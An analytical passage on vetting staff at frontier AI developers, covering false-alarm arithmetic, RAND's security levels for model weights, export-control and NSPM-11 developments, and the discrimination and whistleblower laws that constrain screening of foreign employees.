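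Continuous vetting gives a company a chance to notice people who became disloyal after they were hired, but its false alarms also accumulate. If it wrongly flags 1% of honest staff each year, a company of 5,000 will have 50 false alarms a year, and about 245 honest employees will come under suspicion at least once within five years.

### Whether vetting is worth its errors

Nearly everyone flagged by loyalty vetting is honest, and the vetting is weakest against trained agents. Martin and Mercer judge that insiders recruited and directed by a capable outside power can do the most harm, so the people most likely to get past the checks are also the most dangerous. A pessimist might conclude that vetting for loyalty is barely worth doing.

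Vetting may deter people even if it would not have caught them. The National Research Council thought polygraph screening probably discouraged some violations and some unsuitable applicants, and prompted other people to confess. It based this on field reports and indirect evidence, and found nothing to suggest that people confess more readily to a polygraph than to a dummy machine they believe is real. Deterrence therefore depends on people believing that the screening works, and an intelligence service can judge that for itself. In the earlier example of a state-sponsored candidate, the plan was worthwhile if its chance of success was above 4%, so even vetting that stopped such agents four times out of five would not deter the state. A fraudster with no sponsor has more reason to stay away. But some honest people also have reason to stay away, and the Council warned that screening could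 drive off staff with scarce skills, whom AI developers would struggle to do without.

A stronger reply is that a company can use a flag to decide whom to look at more closely, without rejecting anyone. If a closer look takes 20 hours, examining all 254 flagged people would occupy about three investigators for a year, compared with about 60 for all 5,000 staff. The flagged people include four of the five hostile insiders. The National Research Council likewise recommended using a failed polygraph only as a trigger for detailed investigation, if at all.

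This works only if the closer look is much more accurate than the original check. Doctors can follow a crude screening test with a precise one, but the committee noted that no such follow-up exists for the polygraph. It also found no serious studies of combining the polygraph with other security checks. Google questioned Ding and the Defense Intelligence Agency questioned Montes, but neither interview exposed them. Searching records, such as Ding's network history, is a better follow-up than an interview. Closer attention also burdens the 250 honest people who receive it, especially if most of them share a nationality.

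Vetting is best suited to detecting false identities. Fake applicants are common enough that Anthropic has reported some, so the base rate is less of an obstacle than it is for spies. An honest applicant who is wrongly flagged can usually resolve the problem with another document, whereas no document proves loyalty. Still, the passport officers' 14% error rate shows that an identity check isn't enough on its own. A second officer would cut the error rate to about 2% if their mistakes were unrelated, but an impostor who closely resembles the photograph is likely to fool both. An employer can do better by adding a different kind of evidence, such as a call to a former manager at a number the applicant didn't supply, followed by a meeting in person.

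## Vetting graded by access, and the law that limits it

Under graded vetting, the more damage a person's access would allow, the more closely the employer examines that person. US agencies already grade their jobs this way, as Khawam and Schnabel note in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. A company that investigated every employee as thoroughly as an intelligence agency does would spend most of its effort on people who could do it little harm.

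### Three jobs and three checks

Khawam and Schnabel suggest three tiers of vetting at frontier developers. For most employees, the company would check only their immigration status and whether they appear on government lists of restricted people. For those who query unreleased models, or test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or weapons, it would also review their travel, business ties and contacts in certain countries. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face a check adapted from SEAD-4, the federal guidelines for security clearances, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

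Suppose, with invented figures, that one person in 1,000 is hostile in each of three jobs. A hostile engineer who maintains the billing system and has no access to models could do $1 million of damage. A hostile tester of unreleased models could do $20 million, and a hostile employee who can copy the weights could do $500 million. A basic check costs $100 per person and stops 20% of hostile people, a review of contacts costs $3,000 and stops 40%, and a full investigation costs $30,000 and stops 60%. The table shows what the company gains or loses on average for each person it checks.

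| Job | Expected damage without a check | Basic check | Review of contacts | Full investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer without model access | $1,000 | +$100 | −$2,600 | −$29,400 |
| Tester of unreleased models | $20,000 | +$3,900 | +$5,000 | −$18,000 |
| Person able to copy weights | $500,000 | +$99,900 | +$197,000 | +$270,000 |

The best choice is the basic check for the engineer, the review of contacts for the tester and the full investigation for the person who can copy weights. Different figures would change the point at which each level of vetting becomes worthwhile. The example probably understates the case for grading, because it assumes that hostile people are equally common in all three jobs, whereas an intelligence service would try to place its agent in the job with access to the weights.

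The agent might instead join as a billing engineer, pass the basic check and ask for a transfer a year later. The company therefore needs to vet people again when their access changes, and to base the level of vetting on what they can open, whatever their job title. If the billing engineer can read research code in a shared repository, as some OpenAI staff reportedly could, she belongs in a higher tier.

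Grading also makes false alarms manageable. A check that wrongly flags 5% of honest people, as in the earlier example, would flag only about one of the 20 people who can copy weights, and the company could investigate that person properly.

### Personnel measures at RAND's five levels

RAND sets five security levels for model weights (SL1 to SL5), each matched to a stronger class of attacker than the one before. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 also applies every measure from SL1 to SL3.

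| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main personnel measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic security training for new employees |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Regular compulsory training; fake phishing attacks to find and teach careless staff |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Background checks on everyone; extensive screening every six months for people with access to weights or sensitive systems; an insider threat programme |
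| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | A government-standard insider threat programme; a stricter reliability programme for people with direct access to weights; occasional integrity tests; vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Protection equivalent to that for the most tightly held Top Secret information; nobody works with the system alone; bodyguards and counterintelligence support for key people |

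RAND's security benchmarks first include background checks at SL3. A company could meet the SL2 benchmark without checking anyone's history, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. The stricter programme at SL4 is modelled on the one the US military uses for people who handle nuclear weapons.

SL3 combines vetting with limits on how many people have access. At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface that restricts what comes out, 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. If the groups did not overlap, the company would have to screen up to 170 people every six months.

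The SL3 benchmark also includes training staff to report worrying behaviour. RAND cites a Defense Department study which found that, in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking information, people had noticed such behaviour before the arrest.

### What the newer frameworks add

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels for algorithmic insights. The third includes screening new hires in sensitive roles, random spot checks, and software that learns each user's normal behaviour and reports departures from it.

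At the fourth level, the company combines records of building entry, travel and unusual meetings with the content of staff communications. People with the most sensitive insights must disclose any relationship that could create a conflict of interest or expose them to coercion. They must also take holidays and rotate jobs, so that a stand-in might notice something wrong.

At the fifth level, only people cleared by a single country's government may see the most protected insights, and the company doesn't routinely share them with foreign staff. It may also require some employees to live on site. Even then, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe clearance as an imperfect defence against planted agents.

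A third framework comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that wants frontier AI infrastructure to be able to withstand state attacks by 2028 or 2029. The group says its technical work involves about 100 people, including security engineers from AI developers and government specialists. It published version 0.1 of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in May 2026.

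Under the standard described in the SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture*, a company would sort staff into five sensitivity levels and match their vetting, monitoring and access to their level. It would screen people again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, and also when someone moved to a more sensitive role or monitoring raised a concern. Alternatively, the company could partner with the government and follow the government's rules for investigations. The Task Force describes vetting at the highest levels as an active area of research, and its *Open Questions* asks for evidence on whether private vetting can ever be enough for SL5.

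### How much the frameworks rest on judgement

RAND's interval for people with access to weights is six months at the third of its five levels, while the Task Force's shortest interval is 13 months. Neither interval appears to be based on a measurement of how many hostile insiders a company would catch.

All three frameworks mainly record what experienced people think would work. Only two of the 32 experts RAND interviewed specialised in insider threats, and only three of the 20 who took part in the later study specialised in attacks through people. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

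The figures below are rounded averages of RAND experts' estimates of how likely an attacker would be to succeed against a typical target with each method.

| Attacker | Planting a candidate | Bribing or persuading an employee |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal syndicates and similar groups | Up to 20% | 60–80% |
| Leading state-backed groups | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| The most capable states, in priority operations | Over 80% | Over 80% |

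If these estimates are roughly right, a check at hiring addresses the method that fewer attackers can use. Continuous vetting and access limits matter more against the rest.

Neither RAND study appears to set a rule for referral hiring or for employees who knew each other before they joined. The closest SL4 comes to addressing links between staff is its requirement that guards and electronic systems prevent any one person, or any pair, from physically reaching the weights without further approval. The disclosure rule for insights could reveal a close tie between two colleagues, but it is meant to find conflicts and coercion. The Task Force's triggers for new screening are changes of role and warnings from monitoring, and don't include the arrest of the person who recommended an employee.

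This omission affects how well some technical controls work. One option RAND suggests at SL3 is to let approved researchers take up to 1 gigabyte of output a month from the servers that hold the weights, with perhaps 50 accounts at most. At that rate, one thief would need 1,000 months to remove a terabyte. However, a compressed copy may work nearly as well, so RAND advises companies to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller. One thief could then finish in 100 months, five people working together in 20, and all 50 account holders in two.

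RAND also suggests capping the total output at less than 1% of the weights' size per year. For the same model, that would be under 10 gigabytes a year, so removing 100 gigabytes would take more than ten years. A cap on the total is safer than individual quotas because the limit stays the same however many employees conspire.

### Deemed exports and technology control plans

American law already grades access to some technology by nationality. Under the Export Administration Regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Permanent residents and people with refugee status or asylum don't count as foreign persons. The rule would not have applied to Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, because he is a permanent resident.

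Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have followed the rule for decades. They use technology control plans, which are written procedures for who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

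AI developers have to adapt these plans. A chip maker can record who opened which file, but an AI model can generate controlled information that isn't stored in any file. A tester who asks an unreleased model about chemical weapons might receive an answer that is controlled even if the model isn't. Khawam and Schnabel therefore want developers to log what employees ask internal models and what the models produce.

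They take the idea of reviewing contacts from the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military technology. One section allows certain transfers if the organisation screens employees for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals. That section was written for foreign companies that receive American defence technology, so AI developers can use it as a model, but it doesn't authorise them to share anything.

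Some employees will need a licence even if they pass vetting. Each application covers one person and includes a CV, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere. The employee must stay away from the controlled work while the application is pending. Exceptions let companies share some technology with nationals of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Under ITAR, the government's policy is to refuse licences for them. Khawam and Schnabel expect developers to keep Chinese nationals out of some weapons-related tests while letting them use models for other work.

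In the example of the three jobs, a Chinese billing engineer would probably never need a licence, while a Chinese tester might. For the person who can copy weights, that depends on whether the government controls the weights themselves. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

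### The June 2026 letter

On 12 June 2026, BIS told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or transfer the models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including those in the United States. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access to both models worldwide. It also stopped its foreign employees from using them. After two weeks of negotiation, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began to restore access.

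Under the letter, vetting had no bearing on who needed a licence to use the models. A Canadian researcher needed one even after passing every check, while an unvetted American did not. The June settlement covered only those two models, so the department could send a similar letter about another model or to another company. According to Just Security, the news site The Information reported that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American developers from frontier models, but left the idea out of a June executive order after companies objected.

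### NSPM-11 and help from the government

A week before the letter, the administration issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to secure the most advanced models. It listed "assisting with personnel vetting" as one form of help.

An intelligence agency that already watches a foreign officer and knows whom he meets may recognise a job candidate as one of his contacts, even if the candidate's name, degree and work history are all real. No private investigator can do this. The agency could keep the intelligence secret and give the company only a recommendation. But neither the company nor the candidate could then check the reasoning, so an honest person who knows a suspect, or has a similar name to one, might lose a job and never learn why.

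This help was only a prospect when Khawam and Schnabel wrote about it after the June letter, and it is unclear whether any agency has since vetted anyone for an AI developer. Some security researchers also support a larger government role. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, proposes a national programme covering personnel security as well as hardware and software.

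The White House accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It doesn't appear to require vetting. A company could treat vetting as one of its internal controls, but the accord is voluntary.

### The duty to tell candidates

Most frontier developers are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) regulates background reports. An employer that pays an outside firm to investigate a candidate must explain the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get the candidate's written permission and let the candidate request a copy of the report.

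Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can stop companies from checking for foreign influence. He argued that a counterintelligence assessment is "not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". A planted agent who reads the report would learn what the investigators had missed, and his intelligence service could prepare the next one better.

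But most people who receive an unfavourable report will be honest, and disclosure gives them a chance to correct a mistake, such as a confusion between two people with the same name. Although ICRAA requires an employer to tell candidates that it is vetting them, the employer can commission a report on an employee it already suspects of wrongdoing, such as theft, without warning him first.

Khawam and Schnabel suggest that Congress override the procedural parts of ICRAA and similar state laws for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. That would not fully solve Lyons's problem, because the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires an employer to give a candidate a copy of an outside firm's report before rejecting him over it. Congress made an exception for federal agencies conducting national security investigations, but not for private employers. If the government did the vetting itself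 under NSPM-11, it could keep the sensitive material in its own files.

### Discrimination law

Two federal laws limit how a developer may use information about a candidate's origins. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by national origin, so a company can't reject an engineer because she was born in China. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids employers from preferring citizens over refugees, people with asylum and recent permanent residents. That protection doesn't cover people on temporary visas, though they can still complain of discrimination by national origin.

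Both laws have security exceptions, but the government generally has to impose the requirement. Title VII lets an employer refuse someone who hasn't met a national security requirement that a statute or presidential order imposes on the job. The immigration law lets an employer prefer citizens if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. A voluntary standard probably doesn't qualify, so a developer that adopted the highest level for insights on its own initiative and reserved jobs for citizens with clearances could break the law.

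Employers that apply export rules too strictly can also face discrimination claims. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle the Justice Department's claim that it had demanded unnecessary documents from permanent residents as part of its export checks. The department also sued SpaceX that year, alleging that the company had wrongly cited export law to turn away refugees and people granted asylum. SpaceX denied this, and the department dropped the case in 2025.

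Referral hiring carries a different risk, that of unlawful discrimination. Under Title VII, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a protected group and the employer can't justify it by the needs of the business. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, warns that relying on word of mouth may break the law if most employees belong to one ethnic group and almost all new hires do too. Since people tend to recommend people like themselves, an AI developer could produce that pattern unintentionally.

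Courts have not always agreed with the commission. In 1993 a federal appeals court ruled for a small cleaning company whose Korean owner had hired mostly Koreans by word of mouth. The court reasoned that this was a cheap way to recruit and that the commission hadn't proved he meant to exclude others. A large AI developer with professional recruiters would find it harder to argue that it had no practical alternative. In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects, but applicants can still sue under Title VII or California law.

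If a company lets referred candidates skip a check that others must pass, people outside its network may have a discrimination claim, and a hostile candidate has a reason to find a referrer. Applying the same check to everyone seeking the same access removes both problems.

### Protecting whistleblowers

Monitoring staff to catch thieves can also reveal which employees are talking to a regulator. The fourth level for insights includes monitoring the content of staff communications and reviewing what employees publish. Without separate rules, the team looking for spies would learn who had complained about the company's safety record.

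Several laws restrict how a company may respond when staff disclose information. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. The Act doesn't protect disclosure to a journalist. The US Securities and Exchange Commission forbids anyone from obstructing reports to it of possible securities violations, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. A California law that took effect in January 2026 protects frontier developers' safety staff who report certain catastrophic risks, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

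None of these laws allows an employee to copy model weights to make a point, but they do mean that a company shouldn't treat every contact with an official as a sign of disloyalty. For instance, it could exclude messages to regulators and lawyers from routine monitoring and require someone outside the security team to approve any exception.

### Google DeepMind and British law

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where the Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination based on nationality as well as ethnic or national origins. The Act also protects people on temporary visas, so it is broader than the American rule on citizenship. It allows proportionate discrimination to safeguard national security, but a company would have to justify relying on that exception.

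British employers also have less access to a candidate's past. For most jobs they can get only a basic criminal record check, which leaves out older convictions that the law treats as spent. Candidates can usually ask for the personal data an employer holds about them, although the law exempts confidential references. A company can't buy a government security clearance for an employee, because clearance requires an approved sponsor and a job that needs it. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who report wrongdoing.

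Britain has no general equivalent of the deemed export rule, but American rules can apply in London. They can treat the release of controlled American technology to someone from a third country as an export to that country. The June letter to Anthropic covered foreign persons wherever they were. If Google received a similar letter about a DeepMind model, British citizens in London who had helped build the model would count as foreign persons and need a licence to use it.

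### Whether to restrict foreign staff

The main argument for restricting foreign staff is that their home governments can coerce them. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and officials can pressure a researcher's parents. An engineer may be honest when her employer vets her and still give in to a threat two years later. If the theft of a model could cause a catastrophe, a government might accept turning away many innocent people to prevent one theft. The top level for insights excludes foreign nationals from routine access for similar reasons.

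A ban on hiring foreigners would exclude many leading researchers. Khawam and Schnabel cite a Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. They also cite a MacroPolo count in which 38% of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. China runs programmes to recruit such people. A ban also would not keep out American spies such as Ana Montes and John Walker.

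Khawam and Schnabel want contacts and conduct to decide most cases. This is fairer than judging people by nationality, but contacts can be hard to separate from nationality. A Chinese engineer who phones her parents every week and visits them each New Year travels regularly and has continuing contact with Chinese nationals. A company that rejected everyone with such contacts would in effect be banning Chinese staff. The approach works better if the company treats contacts only as a reason to ask questions and gives more weight to concealment, such as Linwei Ding's.

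People who fear ethnic profiling point to the Justice Department's China Initiative. MIT Technology Review examined 77 of its cases in 2021 and found that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, and about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted. The conviction rate is low partly because some defendants were in China, beyond the reach of American courts. But prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an MIT professor, a year after his arrest, and a judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee.

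The effects went beyond the defendants. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities in 2021 and 2022. They found that 72% didn't feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. The most worried scientists may have been more likely to answer, and those who thought about leaving may not have left. Still, a developer whose researchers feel this way may lose people who know its methods.

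The United States made that mistake with Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Officials revoked his clearance in 1950 because they suspected him of communism. They kept him under partial house arrest for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the missile programme.

For model weights, a developer can avoid part of this dispute by limiting how much anyone can copy. A cap on the total output from the servers limits theft equally by American and Chinese staff, even if vetting wrongly cleared them. No such cap exists for algorithmic insights, so the dispute over whom to trust with them is harder to avoid.
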